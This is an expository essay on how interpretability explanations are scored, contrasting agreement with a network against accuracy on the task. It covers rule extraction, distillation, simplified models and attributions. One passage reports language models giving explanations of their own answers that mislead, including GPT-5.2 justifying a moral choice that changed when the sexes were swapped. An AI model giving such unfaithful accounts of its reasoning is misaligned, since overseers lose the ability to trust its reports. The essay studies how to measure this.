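# Faithfulness to the model and faithfulness to the task in interpretability evaluations

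## Two standards for judging an explanation

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover that rule, or parts of it, in a form people can read. Researchers need some way to tell which of the resulting explanations are good.

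Researchers can compare an explanation with what the network does or with what it should do, and they have used the word "faithfulness" for both. The two comparisons give the same result when the network is right. When it is wrong, an explanation cannot match both the network's answer and the correct one.

### The network, the task and the explanation

A trained network M gives an output M(x) for each input x. The intended function h, which people choose, gives the correct answer h(x). In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) say this choice involves a distribution of prompts, a rule that determines the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. One of their tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "After Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", where the correct continuation is Anna, the name that occurs once.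 They gave 100,000 of these prompts to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and it ranked the repeated name above the correct one on 884 of them. These are its model errors, the inputs where M(x) and h(x) differ.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues compare only the logits of the two names in the sentence and take the name with the higher logit as the model's answer. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, so it is positive when the model is right. Computing it requires h, because the calculation depends on which name is correct.

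To score an explanation by either standard, researchers need it to produce answers, as the network does. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, call such explanations "function-based". The simplest example is a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules built to stand in for the network. A feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a weight for its influence, doesn't produce answers by itself, so researchers usually keep the highly weighted features, reset the others to a baseline value, and run the original network on the result.

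A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its proposers, produces a given behaviour. To get a circuit's answer on x, researchers run the network on x and ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each activation there (the numbers a component passes on) with a value that carries no information about x. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over other inputs. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input, which for IOI is a sentence with the same template and three different names, so that no name repeats. Optimal ablation uses constants learned through optimisation. The same circuit can give different answers under different replacements, so E is the circuit together with its ablation rule.

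### Agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of model faithfulness is agreement, P(E = M), the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the network's answer, including its mistakes. The simplest measure of task faithfulness is accuracy, P(E = h), the share on which the explanation gives the correct answer. Bewley (2020) gives more general forms of both measures for surrogates in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*. Fidelity, the older name for agreement, is one minus the average loss between the surrogate's output and the network's, and accuracy is one minus the average loss between the surrogate's output and h. With a loss of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, these formulas reduce to the two probabilities.

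The formula for an explanation's accuracy, P(E = h), does not include the network M, so a researcher could calculate it without running M. Some task-based scores do use M as a baseline, measuring how much of its performance the explanation retains, but matching a network's level of performance is a much weaker requirement than matching its answers.

Take 1,000 inputs, of which M gets 900 right, and three explanations.

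- Explanation A gives the correct answer on all 1,000.
- Explanation B gives M's answer on the 900 inputs that M gets right. It also reproduces 90 of M's 100 wrong answers exactly, and is correct on the remaining 10.
- Explanation C is wrong on 100 of the inputs that M gets right, and correct on all 100 of M's errors.

| Explanation | Accuracy, P(E = h) | Agreement, P(E = M) | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
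|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 91% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 88.9% | 0% |

A is more accurate, but B agrees more with M. A is the better choice for someone who wants to replace M with something readable. It doesn't help someone who wants to know when M will fail, because it reproduces none of the 100 failures. In the literature on surrogates, this conflict is called the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

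C's accuracy is 90%, the same as M's, so C would get a perfect score on a check that the explanation "performs as well as the model". But C and M never fail on the same input, so C's answer differs from M's on 20% of inputs.

The last two columns split agreement in the way that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Correct agreement is the share of M's right answers that the explanation reproduces, and error agreement is the share of M's wrong answers that it reproduces exactly. If a is M's accuracy, then

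P(E = M) = a × (correct agreement) + (1 − a) × (error agreement).

For B, that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The word "exactly" matters when a task has more than two possible answers, because an explanation can then be wrong on the same input as the network without reproducing the network's error. For example, the correct answer might be 15 when the network outputs 12 and the explanation predicts 17.

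Agreement on answers does not measure how confident the network was. Researchers mostly use the KL divergence to compare whole probability distributions. If p is the network's probabilities and q is the explanation's, the divergence is the sum over possible answers k of p(k) × log(p(k)/q(k)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It also measures faithfulness to the model, since its formula does not include h, but it can rank explanations differently from agreement. Suppose M gives the wrong name a probability of 0.6 and the right name 0.4. An explanation that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 picks the right name, although its KL divergence from M is only 0.024 (in natural logarithms). One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 picks the wrong name, as M does, but has a divergence of 0.31. When M's probabilities are this close, a small numerical discrepancy can lead an explanation to the right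 answer where M gives the wrong one.

### How far apart the two scores can be

The accuracy a of the network M and the accuracy b of the explanation E constrain how much M and E can agree.

For the lower limit, count the inputs on which at least one of them is wrong. These make up at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the total, so both are right on at least a + b − 1. When both are right, they agree. For the upper limit, note that exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b| of the inputs, and there they must disagree. Hence

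a + b − 1 ≤ P(E = M) ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If a + b is below 1, the lower limit is zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the same limits in terms of disagreement, which lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

All three explanations in the example score at one of their limits. A has b = 1, which makes both limits 90%, so any perfectly accurate explanation of this network agrees with it on exactly 90% of inputs. B scores 99%, the top of its possible range of 81% to 99%, and C scores 80%, the bottom of its possible range of 80% to 100%.

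The gap between the highest and lowest possible agreement is twice the smaller of the two error rates. If the network and the explanation are both 90% accurate, they can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases. If both are 99% accurate, agreement must fall between 98% and 100%, regardless of whether the explanation describes how the network works.

A related limit applies to the two scores of a single explanation. E can match one of M and h without matching the other only on inputs where M and h differ, so P(E = M) and P(E = h) differ by at most M's error rate, 1 − a. In the IOI test that rate is 884 in 100,000, so the two scores differ by less than 0.9 percentage points for any explanation. For example, the rule "pick the name that occurs once", written without examining GPT-2, is always right and agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of prompts, but its error agreement is zero.

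The two standards give different results on a harder task. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small four-layer network that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing among 14 candidates. It chose wrongly on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts, so a rule that always gives the correct argument would match its output on only 64.6% of them.

High agreement between accurate systems is partly a matter of chance anyway. *Great Models Think Alike*, a 2025 paper on the similarity of language models (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)), notes that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of samples by luck alone, while for two models at 50% the floor is 25%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran into this problem when they compared image classifiers with people, and they borrowed a correction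 from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa. They count the trials on which two systems are both right or both wrong, subtract the share that independent systems would reach, and divide by the most that is left to gain:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Their version counts two different wrong answers as a match, so it is slightly more lenient than exact agreement. The correction changed how much classifiers and people appeared to have in common. The convolutional networks they tested made errors on much the same images as one another, but their consistency with human observers was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with swapped textures.

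If B copies M's wrong answers and C makes its own, kappa is 0.94 for B, −0.11 for C and 0 for A. These values separate the three far better than the agreement rates of 99%, 80% and 90%. A scores 0 because a perfect solver carries no information about which inputs M gets wrong. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when both systems are perfect, and that a difference in accuracy limits how high it can go, so a low value can reflect unequal accuracy rather than unrelated mistakes. Correct agreement and error agreement, reported side by side, are easier to interpret than kappa.

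However, no formula can make up for a shortage of errors. Zhang and colleagues had to generate 100,000 IOI prompts to collect 884 errors, and they dropped two other tasks because the models made only seven and five mistakes on the test data. An average over all inputs gives almost no weight to the few errors of a highly accurate system, even though, as Geirhos and colleagues remark, those errors reveal the most about how it works.

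### Plausibility

How convincing people find an explanation is separate from both scores. The opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In its worst-case example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and is worse off than with no explanation.

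An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer.

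Two of their guidelines follow from this. The first is that evaluations of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanation's quality, because people who could judge that would already understand the model. The second is that evaluations should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because the model's wrong predictions need interpreting as much as its right ones, and labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. By the second guideline, P(E = h) does not measure faithfulness. P(E = M) fits their account well, since they hold that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's.

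They are right that correct labels push an evaluation towards plausibility, but task faithfulness and plausibility are different. Explanation A could be another neural network that is perfectly accurate but unreadable, and a fluent paragraph can persuade readers of a wrong answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a similar distinction in the reasoning text that language models write before they answer. This text can set out a valid path to the solution without being the computation that produced the answer.

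Jacovi and Goldberg trace the idea of checking decisions to what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report that researchers take this for granted, but half of it is false as stated, because models that reason differently can make the same predictions. Geirhos and colleagues give the standard counterexample from computing, in which Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Matching outputs are therefore necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Checking for mechanism-level agreement, a match in the intermediate steps, requires further tests.

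*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more practical objection, arguing that the model assumption suits language models badly because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. This is a problem for P(E = M), which assumes a single M(x). If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two runs agree only 68% of the time, and it would be unreasonable to expect an explanation to agree with the model more often than that. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the top-scoring option as the model's answer, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by comparing distributions.

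Even with a fixed M(x), perfect agreement is unrealistic, because an explanation that people can read is an approximation that loses information and will deviate from the network on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and complain that researchers keep refuting methods with a single counterexample each. They want researchers to judge faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful in one region of the input space but not in another.

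*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers one such graded score for explanations that language models give of their own answers. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the improvement in accuracy from seeing the explanation, divided by the largest improvement possible. If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose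 to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

This measures model faithfulness for prose explanations, since the predictor has to guess the model's answer rather than the correct one. The measurement worked even on the questions that were moral dilemmas, which had no agreed answer and therefore no h.

### Why an error needs a task

Model faithfulness can be discussed without h until someone calls one of M's outputs an error, which requires h as a standard. Philosophers of computing have made this argument about machines in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports Raymond Turner's view that a specification is whatever has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, and that a system malfunctions only relative to its specification. Turner contrasts specifications with models in the descriptive sense. A description that disagrees with the system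 needs fixing, whereas the system needs fixing if it disagrees with its specification.

That difference closely matches the two standards. Under model faithfulness, E describes M, so a mismatch between them is an error in E. The function h specifies what M should compute, so where M departs from h, the error is in M. An explanation that "corrects" the network's mistakes, as A does, follows the specification where it should describe the network.

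In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a fault in the machinery, such as a broken part. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine runs correctly but still fails at its task. GPT-2's 884 wrong names are errors of conclusion, because every multiplication was correct. Nothing in a log of the computation would distinguish those prompts from the other 99,116.

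*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), a chapter on the philosopher Saul Kripke, extends the argument. We can know that a machine has broken down only by assuming that it computes a particular function. Under a different assumption, the same behavior is normal operation. Likewise, GPT-2 small makes 884 errors if its task is to name the person who occurs once, but none if its task is defined as doing what GPT-2 small does.

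An explanation with 99% or even 100% agreement doesn't show whether the behaviour it describes is acceptable. In the courtroom case, a rule list might reproduce all the model's predictions about defendants. The judge would then know what the model does, but would still need a separate standard to decide whether it should. That standard can also change, since people revise specifications that turn out not to express what anyone wanted. If the researchers relabel some of the prompts, the list of model errors changes and the accuracy of every explanation can change too, while P(E = M) stays the same.

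## Surrogate models: fidelity against accuracy

The conflict between the two standards first came up in rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained network into a set of if-then rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems that stored their knowledge in a neural network and needed a way to explain their conclusions. Some later methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them. Others, known as pedagogical methods, treat the network as opaque and look for rules that map its inputs directly to its outputs.

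Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed these methods and proposed four criteria for judging the rules, known as FACC: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity is P(E = M) and accuracy is P(E = h), both measured on test examples. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has. Under this framework, rules were supposed to meet all four criteria at once. Nine years later, Zhou found that it was still the prevailing framework.

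### TREPAN

TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the mid-1990s, is an example of how researchers used this framework. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik wanted a description that people could understand and that would classify examples as the network does. TREPAN produces this description as a decision tree.

1. The network labels its own training examples. From here on the true labels play no part.
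2. The algorithm expands the node where more detail could add most to the tree's fidelity. Each node's score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by one minus the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A node that 20% of inputs reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.06 and goes ahead of one that 5% reach with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025.
3. It picks a test that splits the inputs at that node. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples as they go deeper, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node and have the network classify them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split. The tests have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
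4. A node becomes a leaf once the network almost certainly gives a single answer for everything that reaches it. The whole tree stops at a set size, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets: heart disease, promoters (a type of DNA sequence), protein-coding regions in DNA, and votes in the US Congress. For comparison, they also ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The first four columns of figures below are theirs. The last two follow from them because each task has only two possible answers, so when the network and the tree are both wrong on an input, they give the same answer. They are both wrong on a fraction (F + 1 − a − b)/2 of the inputs, where F is fidelity, a is the network's accuracy and b is the tree's.

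| Data set | C4.5 accuracy | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 95% | 90% |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 90% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 90.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Voting | 89.2% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97% | 83% |

Craven and Shavlik call the trees close approximations to their networks. That is fair for the averages, but error agreement varies far more than fidelity does. The heart-disease tree reproduces nine in ten of its network's mistakes, and the promoter tree reproduces only four in ten. The promoter tree even matches the correct answers slightly more often than it matches the network, although it learned only from the network's answers. (The promoter set has 468 examples, so the network made only about 44 errors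 on it and the 40% is a rough figure.)

The paper also presents the trees' accuracy as a success. They were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. This accuracy claim is about h, although the method optimises agreement with M. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), helps explain the mixture. In it, Craven gives two usual reasons for learning from examples: to perform a task, and to gain insight into a collection of data. Someone with either aim wants an accurate surrogate, but isn't trying to find out what the network itself does.

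### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou encountered the problem in his own results. Depending on its settings, an extraction algorithm he published with two colleagues in 2003 could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The FACC criteria included both fidelity and accuracy but did not specify which to prioritize.

He considers a new test input t on which the network's answer M(t) differs from the correct answer h(t), and supposes that we can still change the rules' answer on t. Changing it from h(t) to M(t) raises the rules' fidelity but lowers their accuracy, and changing it back does the reverse. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, each measure moves by 0.1 percentage points.

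Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. Where it is right, fixing a wrong rule raises both scores, so a poor set of rules can improve on both for a long time. The conflict matters when the rules are already good. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, but Zhou cites six earlier reports of extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from. Making these rules perfectly faithful would make them less accurate.

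Zhou's explanation is that the field had confused two goals.

- In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is a system that is accurate and readable. The network is a tool for getting there, and researchers can discard it afterwards. Zhou drops fidelity for this goal and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.
- In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand how a trained network works. Here he drops accuracy and keeps fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

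He considers the first goal the main one, since people choose a neural network for its accuracy and would use something else if something else did better. For interpretability the priority is reversed, because the network stays in use and people want to know about it. (Whether to deploy the surrogate in its place is a separate decision.)

Zhou adds that when the goal is understanding, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". If a surrogate is 95% accurate and the network is 90% accurate, the upper limit on agreement in the previous section implies that the surrogate misdescribes the network on at least 5% of inputs. The surrogate's extra correct answers all come from inputs that the network gets wrong. Zhou's wording is a little too strong, since the rules could still describe the network correctly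 on the other 95%. He also overstates the value of fidelity when he treats it as the key to the "working mechanism", because rules can reproduce all of the network's answers through different steps.

His advice has had a mixed reception. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists under output faithfulness a 2021 method by Moradi and Samwald that computes fidelity for each class "using either the true labels or the black-box predictions as reference". When the true labels are the reference, the result is called fidelity but measures accuracy.

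People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a high-fidelity surrogate has captured what makes the network predict well. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested this on synthetic and real regression tasks, where the output is a number. Linear surrogates closely approximated a network's outputs, yet they predicted worse than the network and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees, by contrast, beat trees trained on the data. A linear model fitted to the data by least squares has the lowest squared error on that data of any linear model, so a linear surrogate fitted to the network can at best match it there. Tree-learning programs have no such guarantee and run short of examples, so using the network to label as many additional inputs as needed can help them.

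*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) scores surrogates only on fidelity to the model. A language model examined medical prediction models by querying them, as TREPAN does, and built surrogates of what it found. The researchers had planted flaws in copies of the models, and they scored each surrogate against the log-odds of the model under audit, flaws included, rather than patient outcomes. On average, the language model's surrogates were off by 0.126, a factor of about 1.13 in the odds, and those of the analyst in the comparison were off by 0.186. If the researchers had scored against patient outcomes, a surrogate could have scored higher by leaving out a planted flaw.

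### Agents

Bewley applies Zhou's distinction to agents, such as programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or drive a car. There is usually no list of correct actions to compare an agent's actions with, so researchers measure its task performance by its value, which is the total reward it is expected to collect, with later rewards counting for less. For an agent's surrogate, value therefore replaces accuracy as the measure of task performance.

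A surrogate's high reward is not evidence of fidelity. If the original agent crashes often, a surrogate can earn more reward by avoiding the crashes, but it then fails to show the behaviour that most needs explaining. Matching the original's reward is not enough either, because very different policies can earn the same reward. Explanation C in the previous section had the same fault, since it matched the network's accuracy but reproduced none of its errors.

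Fidelity becomes ambiguous too, because it depends on the situations in which the two agents are compared. Bewley lists three options: the situations that the original agent meets, those that the surrogate meets when it is in control, and a selection of especially interesting ones. These can give different scores, since an agent's actions affect what it meets next and small differences add up. He calls this covariate shift. If a surrogate agrees with the original on 99.9% of single decisions and its disagreements are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 decisions without a disagreement. After the first disagreement, it may be in situations where nobody has measured its fidelity.

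Bewley found several papers that optimise one of these quantities and then report another. One was his own, in which he and his colleagues fitted decision trees to driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies' actions on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another, Coppens and colleagues fitted a tree to an agent that plays a Mario game and then measured the tree's reward, which levelled off about 30% below the agent's.

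Bewley's most worrying example is a 2018 paper by Bastani and colleagues. They trained a tree on situations that the tree itself encountered, then analysed the tree to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. A proof about a surrogate applies to the original agent only where the two agree, and Bewley doubts that this one carries over because the agent may encounter different situations from the tree.

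Bewley advises against deploying the surrogate when the goal is to interpret an agent. He compares deploying it to fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

A readable surrogate has to be simple, which might be the only reason its fidelity is low. Researchers can check this with knowledge distillation, in which they train one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student doesn't need to be readable, so it can be as large as the teacher.

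Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students copy their teachers. They trained the students only on the teachers' outputs, without the true labels, and reported accuracy and agreement with the teacher separately. In an easy case, with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a student given enough examples agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images.

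Copying worked much less well with larger networks. On film reviews, a single teacher classified 79.4% correctly as positive or negative. A student with the same architecture got 80.4%, but the two agreed on only 86.5% of the reviews. By the two-answer formula above, the student reproduced about 65% of its teacher's errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the teacher scored 74.8% and the student 75.3%, with 85.5% agreement. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can beat its teacher only if the copying has failed, since a perfect copy would have the same accuracy.

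They also found Zhou's dilemma in modern networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, they trained a student on increasing numbers of synthetic images labelled by the teacher. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, because the ensemble was much more accurate than the student and copying it mostly corrected the student's mistakes.

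Some of the agreement that Stanton and colleagues measured had little to do with copying. To estimate how much, they trained other students in the same way from a different teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Few evaluations of surrogates include this control, though it requires only one more training run. If a surrogate of another network agrees with the target network just as well, we learn very little about the target from its own surrogate's fidelity.

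The students failed to match their teachers mainly because training didn't find the right weights. More capacity, other architectures and different distillation data barely helped. In one test the student had the same ResNet-20 architecture as its teacher, so an exact copy was possible. It agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student still settled on a poor solution, but with 37.5%, agreement came close to 100%. So even when a surrogate has low fidelity, another of the same kind might match the model more closely.

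Two studies from 2025 disagree about how closely fidelity is related to performance. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger ones. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest models by up to 10%, but students that agreed more with their teachers did not perform better. On all six sets of arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, and two of the correlations were statistically significant. On eight commonsense tests, there was no significant relationship.

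They also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote out before answering. The similarity of this reasoning had almost no correlation with arithmetic performance (−0.25 to 0.01). The comparison used BLEU, which scores overlapping sequences of words, so it measured wording more than reasoning, although a second measure based on sentence meaning gave nearly the same ranking.

The negative correlations on arithmetic are weaker evidence that imitation does harm than they seem. Larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation and were also better at arithmetic, so size alone could produce a negative correlation. The teacher's signal clearly mattered to the students, since one student's arithmetic score fell from 55.9% to 5.9% when Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to the signal.

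In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied the amount of training data. For each amount, they trained one student on true labels and one on a teacher's outputs. Distillation helped most when data was scarce. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student scored 25.5 points higher. With all the data, the gain was 2.1 points. Across dataset sizes, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the gain in agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore propose revising the conclusions of Stanton and colleagues.

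Both findings fit Zhou's argument, given how accurate each set of students was relative to the teacher. A student at 35% is far below a teacher at about 74%, so nearly everything it learns from the teacher is both true and faithful. Accuracy and agreement also tend to rise together for arithmetic reasons. With a teacher at 74.4%, a student at 35.4% can agree with it on between 10% and 61% of images, and a student at 60.9% on between 35% and 86%. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if distillation had no special tendency to copy the teacher's mistakes. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtract the agreement of a student trained on labels from the same data, but that student was less accurate, so the subtraction doesn't remove the effect. Students of an independent teacher would have been a better control. When student and teacher are about equally accurate, they disagree mostly on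 inputs that one of them gets wrong, and more agreement on those inputs doesn't always mean more accuracy.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined the practice of studying an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. It found that similar predictions didn't guarantee that the same parts of the input influenced both models, and neither did similar internal mechanisms. The paper recommends validating a stand-in at whatever level the researcher plans to analyse.

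### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

All these scores depend on which inputs researchers use for the comparison. P(E = M) is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a surrogate can be faithful on one distribution and unfaithful on another. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on every familiar input and on 60% of inputs of a new kind. If 1% of the test inputs are of the new kind, its fidelity is 99.6%. If the network is then used in a setting where half the inputs are of the new kind, the surrogate's fidelity drops to 80%.

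Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with a kind of surrogate common in interpretability research. Researchers replace some of the network's internal activations with a simpler version that they can inspect, rather than training a separate model, and then draw conclusions about the original network from the simplified one. Sparse autoencoders are a more recent way of simplifying the activations.

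In their first experiments, Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 correctly nested bracket sequences, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The task was to predict the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The networks seemed to solve it in two steps. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second layer used the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

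That second step relies on attention. The network compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. The researchers simplified it in three ways.

- Dimensionality reduction: they kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering: they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each with the centre of its group.
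- One-hot attention: they made the network take all its information from the single best match, where the original spreads its attention over several positions.

They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. They then measured how often each version made the same prediction as the original and how similar their attention patterns were. They tested this on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, sequences with unfamiliar patterns, and sequences nested deeper than any in training.

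On familiar patterns, the simplified network needed only four of the original 32 dimensions to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. It had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost the finer differences that the original needed to generalise. On deeper nesting, the original got about 75% right. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The two made similar mistakes at shallow depths, so the simplified version could help explain those mistakes, but not the ones at greater depths.

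In these cases the simplified network made the original look less capable than it was. One-hot attention matched the original well on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so made the original look more capable than it was. The gain came mostly at greater depths and where the original attended most to the right bracket. In those cases the original also gave some attention to other brackets, which seems to have caused mistakes that one-hot attention avoids by attending only to the right one.

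The one-hot version improves task faithfulness but fails on model faithfulness, for the reason Zhou gave in 2004. Someone who used it to predict how the network handles deep nesting would expect the network to succeed on inputs where it fails. They would also misunderstand how the network works, since the simplification removed the apparent cause of the errors. An accuracy score wouldn't show either problem and would rank the one-hot version above the network it is meant to describe.

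Friedman and colleagues then trained larger, four-layer transformers to predict the next character of computer code. The training data were Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, and the test data were more deeply nested Java and code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they used dimensionality reduction to simplify one attention head (a unit that performs one such comparison) at a time. Agreement between the simplified and original models was statistically significantly lower for the unfamiliar languages than for Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in code written by people also indicates which bracket comes next.

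The drop was larger for predictions that require precise copying or matching, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function, than for spaces and keywords. The head that mattered most for repeated names appeared to be an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it. Simplifying this head alone cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages.

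These figures cover only the characters that the original network predicted correctly, so agreement means that the simplified network was correct too. The paper's appendix reports lower agreement overall on the characters that the original network got wrong, even in the language it was trained on. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar languages was generally smaller for these characters.

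The effect doesn't appear in every test. When networks translated short instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands, simplification did no extra damage on instructions that used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small but consistent amount on sequences longer than those in training. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough, because a feature can matter for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variation that these methods preserve. They simplified only one component at a time in small networks, and suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would make the discrepancies larger.

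## Feature attributions checked against the expected reasons

A feature attribution, unlike a surrogate, produces only weights for the parts of a single input. For images, researchers usually draw these weights as a saliency map, in which the most important pixels are the brightest.

A common way to test attributions is to ask people which features should matter and measure how well the highest-weighted features match their choices. People might choose words of praise or complaint in a film review, or the tumour in a medical scan.

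*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this test goes wrong. A network learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has many more cancer cases and adds a small timestamp to the corner of its images, so the network can do well by detecting the timestamp.

Suppose the network relies on the timestamp, and a radiologist has marked the tumour in one of the images. An attribution that puts 95% of its weight on the timestamp is right about the network but does badly on the test, because at most 5% of its weight can fall inside the radiologist's marks. An attribution that puts 95% on the tumour passes easily, even though it is wrong about the network. Anyone who used this test to choose an attribution method would therefore pick one that fails to reveal the shortcut,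 although finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use attributions.

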